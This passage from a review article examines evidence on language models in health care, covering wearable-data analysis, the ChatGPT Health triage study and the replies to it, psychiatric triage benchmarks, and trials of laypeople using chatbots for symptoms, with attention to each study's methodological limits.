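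The 45 members of the public who used the systems also preferred the new agent, but its average lead over the comparison systems was only 4.6% in their ratings, compared with 17.1% in the experts'. Users apparently found it hard to see much of what made an answer better or worse.

*Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design that relies on fixed checks. The system used GPT-5.6 Sol to turn 14 to 60 days of Fitbit records into sleep advice. Code calculated the statistics, and a program checked the numbers in the advice against the records. The model also had to base its advice on summaries of sleep research, selected from a prepared set of 22. A separate review then used the advice, the person's data and all 22 summaries to identify which summaries the advice needed, without access to the original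 selection. If the two selections differed, the system revised its work.

Tan and colleagues used the results to train models small enough to run on a user's own device, and report that even the smallest outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT Health. But the same system produced both the training and test cases, which gave models trained on its style an advantage. Medical students rated the smallest model's advice 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. The human evaluators came from the research team, so an independent test could well be less favourable.

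### Models trained on health outcomes

PHIA and PH-LLM can describe a month of sleep, but neither was trained on data about people's later heart health. To predict disease, a model needs examples that pair body data with an outcome, such as a year of heart readings from each of 100,000 people and a record of who had a heart attack in the next five years. During training, the model estimates each person's probability of the outcome and is penalised when the estimate is far from what happened. Researchers can then test whether its probabilities are well calibrated for new people.

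A chat model has usually learned from text about heart rates and heart attacks. If it labels a resting heart rate of 66 "slightly concerning", it has produced the kind of comment that people write about such a number. The comment may be sensible, but no one has checked that wording against health outcomes.

In *Large language models in medical time series analysis*, Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026) review attempts to combine language models with the analysis of body signals. Specialised models can detect useful patterns in these signals, but they usually output a fixed label or a risk score. A language model can explain the result, answer follow-up questions and take a patient's history into account, but it may also add claims that the signal doesn't support or give different answers to similar questions. Han and colleagues note that large trials on new patients are still rare.

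A common method for giving a language model a heart recording is to cut the recording into short stretches and use a separate network to convert each stretch into a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. Training then links the shapes in the signal to a diagnosis or a written report. Pasting a column of heart rates into a chat gives the model the digits as text and involves no such training.

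In a separate experiment with PH-LLM, Cosentino and colleagues trained an added component on data from 4,978 people to predict their answers to survey questions about sleep. The component used the average and variability of 20 measures over 15 days. With it, PH-LLM did about as well as conventional statistical models. PH-LLM couldn't match them when it received the data only as text, even with several worked examples in the prompt. The survey answers dated from the start of the study, so the experiment tested whether PH-LLM could recognise poor sleep rather than forecast it.

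Rosenblattl and colleagues trained a model to predict health outcomes from a week of Apple Health data. Adding written descriptions of the signals to the training improved its results in 29 of 32 comparisons with the same model trained without them. That improvement doesn't show that the predictions are good enough to act on. Training on outcomes makes it possible to measure how good the predictions are, but they may turn out to be poor.

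### Lab results and clinic notes

Lab reports and clinic notes are mostly text, so they are closer to what language models learn from. Heydari and colleagues gave models the wearable data, written information and PDF lab reports of 30 people and had five clinicians assess the models' health summaries. The clinicians judged plain Gemini's summaries comprehensive 64.2% of the time and the purpose-built agent's 96.4% of the time. Both did worse at linking the different kinds of data, with Gemini scoring 50.0% and the agent 79.4%.

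The clinicians rated 65% of the agent's summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of Gemini's. They saw little or no potential for harm in 83% of the agent's summaries, mild potential harm in 15%, and moderate to severe potential harm in 2%. About one in six summaries therefore had at least mild potential for harm, which is a high rate for a document that a patient might read alone. The records were limited to blood tests, so the study doesn't show how well the agent would handle years of letters from different hospitals.

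Models also make errors in the narrower task of copying facts out of notes. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model took an average of 16 seconds to fill in a form from a radiation oncology note. On the test notes, 83.8% of its entries matched the existing data, and in 8.6% of cases it gave a different specific value. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the existing data was wrong. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct, and a patient who compares a chatbot's summary with an old record can't assume that the record is right.

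Neither study tested what patients understood from the output. Readers of a summary can catch a wrong value more easily than an omission. They can check a cholesterol figure against the lab report within a minute, but they have to read the whole report to discover that the summary left out an abnormal kidney result. A chatbot is therefore more dependable for finding a passage in a long record than for deciding which parts a patient can ignore.

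### Which questions get reliable answers

Lee and colleagues' results by question type are the best guide to how well language models analyse wearable data, though none of these scores is from a model that could run code.

| Question about the person's data | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| How often did a measure leave its usual range? | 94.4% | 74.8% |
| What do the readings for one measure look like overall? | 88.2% | 77.4% |
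| Were there unusual episodes? | 82.4% | 58.8% |
| Which two measures are most strongly linked? | 68.3% | 15.3% |
| What shape does the trend have? | 61.5% | 41.0% |
| How long did a measure take to recover? | 35.9% | 37.0% |
| What does one measure imply about another? | 26.1% | 25.8% |

Language models are most reliable at counts and simple summaries, and using code should make these answers more reliable. The question "How many nights did I sleep less than six hours in October?" specifies a measure, a period and a calculation, and the user can check a week of the data by hand. The answer can still be wrong if the watch was on its charger for half the month, so the number of nights with data matters as much as the result.

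Accuracy falls when a model has to connect several measures or follow one over time. Models score low on recovery time, which requires them to establish what is normal for the person, find where the disturbance began and decide when it ended. An error in any of these steps changes the number of days. Answering "Is my poor sleep raising my heart rate?" is harder still, since a third factor, such as illness or alcohol, can affect both measures.

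Answers to questions about the future, or about health as a whole, are the least reliable, and more data or better code won't fix that on its own. Someone who wants to know "Am I getting fitter?" can get a much better answer by asking for their average resting heart rate in each month since they bought their current watch, with the number of days behind each average. A chatbot that can run code can calculate those figures, which will show whether the watch's readings fell, though that is less than the person wanted to know.

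## Whether ChatGPT Health recognises a medical emergency

Doctors can often agree on whether a person should go to hospital now, even if they may not agree on a grade for that person's heart health. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent. In February 2026, news outlets ran headlines saying that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged more than half of medical emergencies.

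The figure comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team, from Mount Sinai in New York, ran its main test from 9 to 11 January, starting two days after OpenAI announced the product. ChatGPT Health then ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, with reasoning switched on.

### Sixty written cases and 960 answers

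The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They then varied four details in each of these 60 vignettes (short written patient cases): the patient's race and sex, an obstacle to care such as a lack of transport, and a remark from someone else, such as a friend who said it was nothing serious. Each detail had two options, so every vignette had 16 variants, for a total of 960 messages.

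ChatGPT Health had to explain its answer, choose one of four letters and state its confidence as a percentage. The prompt required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians on the team had set the right answers using clinical guidelines, accepting either of two neighbouring letters for half of the vignettes and only one letter for the rest.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
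|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The low score in the first row is less serious than it looks. One patient had had a sore throat for three days and a slightly raised temperature. When the message gave only his symptoms, 13 of 16 responses sent him to a doctor within 24–48 hours, often to test for strep, a bacterial infection. When it included a negative strep test, all 16 told him to stay at home. Few people with a sore throat already have a test result, so advising them to get one is reasonable.

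Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the chatbot told 64.8% of "safe individuals" to seek immediate care. Most of those responses actually recommended a scheduled doctor's visit, and none recommended going to an emergency department.

### What the 52% consists of

The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions. One patient was a 36-year-old man with asthma who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other was a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes and ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of the 64 responses.

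| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 5 of 16 |

ChatGPT Health didn't tell the patient to go to the hospital in 88% of responses about asthma and 16% of those about ketoacidosis, and the headline figure is the average of the two. For ketoacidosis, 27 of the 32 responses did tell the patient to go, although Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Health didn't.

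Before publication, a journal reviewer pointed out that the study had few emergency vignettes. The researchers reply in the *Peer Review File* that the sample is small but the failures "are not ambiguous". They also added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

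Pooling these responses with the original 64 would give 33 under-triaged responses out of 192, or 17%. This estimate is no better than 52%, because both figures depend on which conditions the researchers happened to choose. The textbook cases also date from 27 January, and OpenAI may have changed the product by then. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants hardly affected the answers, so the study isn't really 960 separate tests. Sixteen similar answers about one man's asthma are strong evidence of how the product handles that case, but they reveal little about how it handles emergencies in general.

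### A warning sign named and then discounted

In the asthma vignette with measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described the level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure", noted that the man could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

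The under-triaged responses to ketoacidosis likewise correctly identified the condition as "early" or "mild" but recommended care outside hospital, although Ramaswamy and colleagues regard even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency. They conclude that the model recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how a condition will develop. That fits the results, but two conditions are too few to establish it, and a model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer.

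This kind of error is harder for a user to catch than a wrong birthday. The model was right that the man's carbon dioxide was raised and that he could speak in full sentences, so checking those facts would not have exposed the problem. The model's stated confidence wouldn't have helped either, because it averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and among variants of the same vignette it didn't predict which answers were right.

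### Remarks from friends and the crisis banner

The remarks from other people affected the recommendation only in borderline cases, for which the physicians accepted two answers. The recommendation differed from the model's baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this effect anchoring.

The abstract describes relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, but the study also used remarks that raised a false alarm. It reports that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40. Of the 32 shifted recommendations that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The evidence that irrelevant remarks make borderline advice less stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that a reassuring friend makes it dangerous.

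Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, although the study was too small to rule one out. In the ketoacidosis case that included blood test results, for example, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the white patient in 1 of 8 responses and the Black patient in 4 of 8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The study also examined a banner that ChatGPT displays below some answers. It reads "Help is available" and links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and named a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, even though normal blood tests don't lower the risk of suicide.

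The researchers then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, which brought the total to 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared for only four of the 14. For the three patients who named a method, it appeared in one of six vignettes. For a patient who had daily suicidal thoughts but named no method, it appeared in 23 of 32 responses.

In a Mount Sinai press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the senior researcher Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for that is thin, because the comparison singles out the one patient for whom the banner worked best. Across all the patients who named no method, the banner appeared in 3 of 8 vignettes, compared with 1 of 6 for those who named one. The researchers told the journal's reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship with severity.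 There is much stronger evidence that the banner was unpredictable, which is a serious problem because nobody could take its absence as a sign that a person was safe.

Digital Health also reported that the tool "frequently fails to detect suicidal ideation", which confuses the banner with the answer above it. All 32 responses to the 27-year-old recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, one of the two levels of urgency the physicians accepted.

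### The same cases in other formats

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes an X post by a member of OpenAI's health team. According to the post, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases when OpenAI reran the evaluation and let it answer freely. But the figure doesn't show how many of those patients the model would eventually have sent to hospital.

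*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the same objection in much more detail. The researchers, based in Australia, tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead of ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available there.

The first of its two studies used 17 new scenarios, which language models drafted under a physician's direction. Five models averaged 63.6% accuracy in the exam-like format and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. One experiment used an asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

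| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The difference for the first three models is as large as it could practically be, and an earlier version of the paper concluded, roughly, that it refuted the 52% figure. But the experiment used a single case that wasn't one of Mount Sinai's, and the second study, which used the original vignettes, gave a different result.

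In the second study, six models answered all 60 vignettes in four formats. A physician checked that the versions in a patient's wording kept the same facts and urgency, and the team replaced eight that didn't. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also the judges that converted all the free-text answers into letters. The last column refers to the four vignettes that the 52% is based on.

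| Wording and form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter required | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter required | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now made the models look worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance, and changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability".

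The 50% includes answers that told patients to be seen the same day, so it doesn't mean that the models told half of these patients to wait. A typical answer to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case told the man to check his glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", which falls between C (24–48 hours) and D (now). The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, and they often chose C. Every free-text answer they scored as under-triage got a C. When the same message required a letter, all 12 responses were D.

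About 60% of the free-text answers to the 60 vignettes gave advice that depended on information the model hadn't been given. In a real conversation, the man could reply with his glucose reading and the model could revise its advice. But the test ended after one message, so it scored the model's first advice as its final decision. Even so, a frightened person might not follow conditional advice correctly, and real users often leave out details that a written case supplies.

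A physician on the team, who had emergency experience, rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately. That label accounts for 28 of the original 33 errors. One physician's view of a small sample doesn't settle whether the label was right, but the three physicians who set it were also on the team whose study depended on it.

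The reply also has weaknesses. Each format produced a new answer, so the design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also compare their 17% with ChatGPT Health's results on the four basic prompts, without the variations, where it under-triaged one of four. But for the symptoms-only asthma case, the basic prompt happened to produce the only D in 16 responses, so the one-in-four figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was.

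In the team's own data, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis described only by its symptoms in all 8 variants without a friend's comment, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16 variants. The samples are small, but the results suggest that anchoring on a friend's comment can change some models' advice in a clear emergency as well as in a borderline case.

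### Does free text generally make advice less urgent?

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms of answer across 12 models on a much larger set of 527 cases, including some of Mount Sinai's, each with a single right level of urgency. Every model under-triaged more and over-triaged less when it replied in conversation than when it had to pick a letter. Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rate rose from 7% to 26%, and GPT-5.4's from 9% to 18%. These rates cover all levels of urgency, so suggesting home care instead of an appointment in a few weeks also counts as under-triage.

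The scoring of conversations is uncertain here too. Two of the researchers read the same 132 replies and agreed on the urgency each conveyed only 73% of the time. The judge model agreed with each of them at least as often. If trained readers disagree this often, patients may well disagree too, and some of the measured under-triage may reflect advice that is itself unclear.

Doctors also disagree about the cases themselves. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate each of 667 cases, and the ratings for about a third were too far apart to establish a right answer. But the researchers kept Mount Sinai's labels for its cases, so the panel didn't reconsider the disputed asthma case.

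Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the effect inside three small models whose weights are public. Using a simple statistical classifier, they could predict from a model's internal activity whether emergency care was among the right answers for a case. The classifier worked about equally well in both formats while the model was processing the case description, but the signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns what it has recognised into an answer. But the effect varied by model. With patient-style messages, requiring a letter lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and raised it by 10 in a larger one.

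### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of emergencies. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 cases, covering emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal, and a psychiatrist reviewed them. The 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, received each case as a single long message and had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

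They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. The explanations resembled those in the asthma case. They often noted that the person was deteriorating badly, then justified a less urgent recommendation because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Nearly all the confidence ratings given were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

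Of the models' 786 errors, 97% were in the other direction, recommending more urgent care than the case needed. The models were right about only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, the second-lowest level of urgency, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best at that level in the Mount Sinai study. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that models tend towards the middle of the scale because their training data contain too few extreme cases. If so, the effect doesn't occur in all models and kinds of illness.

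Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. A test that counts only missed emergencies doesn't penalise over-triage, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would look safe. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so such a program would have been right 50% of the time, compared with 89% for the six models.

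Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran a version in which the models wrote one sentence of advice instead of choosing a level. The models recommended immediate care in 96.2% of emergencies, slightly more than the 94.4% in the main test, so free text doesn't always increase under-triage. One possible reason is that a single sentence leaves little room for the conditional plans that were hard to score in the Australian study.

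The results may not apply to the chatbots people use, because the team tested the underlying models through developer interfaces. The messages were also unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

### Respiratory questions, asked twice

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. In July they put 150 questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through the companies' websites, and repeated every question about ten days later. Two respiratory physicians scored the free-text replies without knowing which model had written each one. Their scale had a separate level for same-day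 care, and they scored conditional advice by the part that applied to the symptoms in the question. This avoided much of the difficulty with the four letters.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| All warning signs recognised in emergencies | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Both answers led to the same action | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
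| Answers contradicted each other | 1 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 5 of 150 |

The first two rows come from the first round, and the last two compare both rounds. ChatGPT's answers were much more consistent than the grades it had given Fowler in January, although the task and the model were different. A model that gives the same bad advice twice still counts as consistent, so consistency doesn't show that the advice is safe. With 50 emergencies, an observed rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%.

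Free users of the released ChatGPT Health got GPT-5.5 Instant, so the results for ChatGPT-5.5 may be the closest guide to the advice they received. However, the website didn't show the exact model version, and the test used no connected health records.

A newer model doesn't necessarily miss fewer emergencies. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 models on 45 cases, ten times each. Two of the cases were emergencies, and every model except GPT-5 recognised both every time. GPT-5 missed the emergency in 2 of 20 trials without reasoning and in 3 of 20 with it. Two emergency cases are too few to rank the models.

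### What doesn't depend on the format

Something about ChatGPT Health in January probably contributed to the 52%, because other systems did better with the same prompt format. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches the medical literature. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and remarks from friends had no measurable effect. The six models in the Australian study under-triaged 17% with the original format. The small model that ChatGPT Health ran on may have contributed to its result. In AcuityBench, GPT-5-mini under-triaged more than any of the other seven proprietary models when it had to choose a letter.

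The result for the symptoms-only asthma case was the most persistent. In every format, the six models in the Australian study usually recommended less than immediate emergency care, as ChatGPT Health had done in 15 of 16 responses. This could be a dangerous error or a defensible judgement, because doctors disagree about whether the case should be labelled an emergency.

The evidence is much firmer for textbook emergencies, all four of which ChatGPT Health recognised every time. Most models also recognise most emergencies when someone describes them fully. But Xiao and colleagues found missed emergencies in ordinary free-text answers from all three chatbots, so requiring models to answer with a letter can't be the whole explanation for the misses. A percentage for "emergencies missed" is informative only alongside the conditions tested, the form of the answer and how the study scored "get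 seen today". None of these studies tested the version of ChatGPT Health that OpenAI released in July.

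## What happens when members of the public ask a chatbot about symptoms

In most triage tests, researchers write the patient's case and type it in themselves. But someone asking a chatbot about a bad headache has to decide what to mention, make sense of the reply and choose what to do next. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested all of these steps with 1,298 adults in the UK.

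Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions each scenario could point to. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them at home, chose a level of care, and named all the conditions they considered relevant.

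The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers, and an answer counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

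| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

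People without a chatbot were better at naming relevant conditions. A little under half of their answers included one, and their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbots made no measurable difference to the level of care people chose. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough.

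### Where the right answer got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often when a participant described the case. To explain such drops, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A model can answer that question sensibly without identifying the bleed or blood clot causing the symptoms. One participant seems to have withheld details to check the model's suggestions against them.

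The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as it received more details. In two others, it wrote about a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". All the participants lived in the UK, but a model gave one of them part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

In the most alarming example, two participants described the brain bleed in very similar messages. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sampling variation or the small differences in wording could have caused the split, and two transcripts aren't enough to tell which. Newer models can be inconsistent even when the wording is identical. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when researchers entered the same cases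 repeatedly, GPT-5 gave right advice on some attempts and wrong advice on others in 42% of the cases.

The second loss occurred after the model had answered. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. This is unsurprising, since someone who could tell which suggestions were correct would have needed a chatbot less. Two participants seem to have relied on human-like cues, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

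Part of the second loss comes from the counting method. The 65.7% includes every conversation in which GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition, and participants named only about 60% as many conditions as the models had suggested. A shorter list has fewer chances of a match, even if conditions are dropped at random. List length may also inflate the 94.7%, because a model asked for all relevant conditions can easily list five or six.

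Command R+ named a relevant condition in more conversations than the other two models did, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error overlap, so its users may not have done worse. Still, the result suggests that improving a model's suggestions won't help much if users can't tell which ones to keep.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

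Developers often support claims about medical ability with MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores with how well participants using those models did on the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. That gap is unsurprising. More seriously, the exam scores were largely unrelated to the participants' scores, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while participants scored below 20%.

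An exam question describes the patient in medical terms and includes the facts needed to answer it, selected by someone who knew the answer. The headache's sudden onset is already in the question, and no layperson has to choose between the model's suggestions afterwards. Exams therefore leave out both steps where the participants' conversations went wrong.

Simulated patients did not match the real participants, even though they also hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their results were also far too uniform: in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

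The simulated patients didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard, either. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 30 points higher on one scenario than another, real users scored only about 10 points higher at choosing the level of care. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A likely reason is that every simulated patient was the same model with the same text in its prompt, while the 1,298 real people differed in what they noticed, what they left out and how much they trusted a machine.

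### What the trial leaves open

The participants worked from written scenarios and weren't ill themselves. Unlike them, someone with real symptoms can describe how the pain feels and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened, tired or in too much pain to type. It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse. The scenarios did include irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered, as patients do. All ten scenarios were about common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones.

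The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now very old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit.

On their project page, Bean and colleagues go further than in their paper, writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The first claim doesn't fit the result that the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, and "still" is a strong word for a study of 2024 models published in 2026. The trial supports the second claim for naming conditions, but the groups didn't differ measurably in choosing a level of care.

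### Trials with other systems and newer models

Giving the model a complete description doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people in Germany to judge how urgent a case was before and after seeing a computer's advice about it. Real patients had written the cases while deciding whether to seek care, and the researchers had entered them in full. Advice from ChatGPT did not improve participants' accuracy (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%.

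The trial dates from March 2024, before the Oxford one, and its participants saw only a results page and couldn't ask questions. But it shows that laypeople can benefit from a computer's advice about symptoms. In separate interviews, the team heard complaints about generic responses and too much information, which may partly explain why people don't always take in good advice. There is also limited room for improvement in triage. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople.

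Google ran a much larger trial with people who had real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 American Fitbit users to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One worked like an ordinary chatbot and let users decide what to mention. The other four had instructions to interview users. Two of these asked the questions doctors usually ask, such as where the pain is and when it started, and the other two chose their own.

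The researchers counted a chatbot as right if any of its top five diagnoses matched the one the participant reported from their doctor. The chatbots that interviewed users were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that didn't. Those that covered doctors' usual questions were right 77.51% of the time, compared with 72.07% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than SymptomAI, although they might have asked different questions if they had conducted the interviews.

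Breda and colleagues contrast their results with the 34.5% from the Oxford trial, but that figure is based on what participants concluded, while their own results are based on what the chatbot listed. The comparable Oxford figures are the 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations in which a model named a relevant condition. Compared with those, the chatbots that interviewed users did at most somewhat better, and the two trials used different cases.

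SymptomAI also had no group without AI, and the researchers scored the chatbot's list, so the trial can't show whether anyone made a better decision. Only 1,228 participants, about one in eleven, reported a doctor's diagnosis. Some had received it before the conversation, so they may have given more informative descriptions than someone who had no idea what was wrong.

In another study, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation live. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real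 patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. The patients had already decided to see a doctor, so the study doesn't show whether the chatbot would have helped them decide.

A trial in China comes closer to the Oxford design. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared a chatbot built on a language model with an ordinary internet search. According to its registry entry, 6,360 people took part and the trial ended in July 2025. The university doesn't appear to have published the results.

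It is therefore unknown whether the gap between what models can do and what their users achieve has narrowed. Finding out would require a trial that gives laypeople a current model and compares their decisions with those of a control group. No such trial seems to have been published for any model released in 2026.

### Advice first, questions later

SymptomAI's results suggest that chatbots should interview people about their symptoms, but ordinary chatbots often give advice first. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into ChatGPT, which was running GPT-5.5 Instant, in July 2026. The reply listed the symptoms of food poisoning, recommended small sips of fluid and bland food such as toast, and then listed warning signs. It asked about age, medical conditions and other details only at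 the end. A person with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might well have stopped reading before the warning signs and questions.

Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a vague or misleading first message and a description a clinician could act on. Tests that start with a complete case can't measure this gap.

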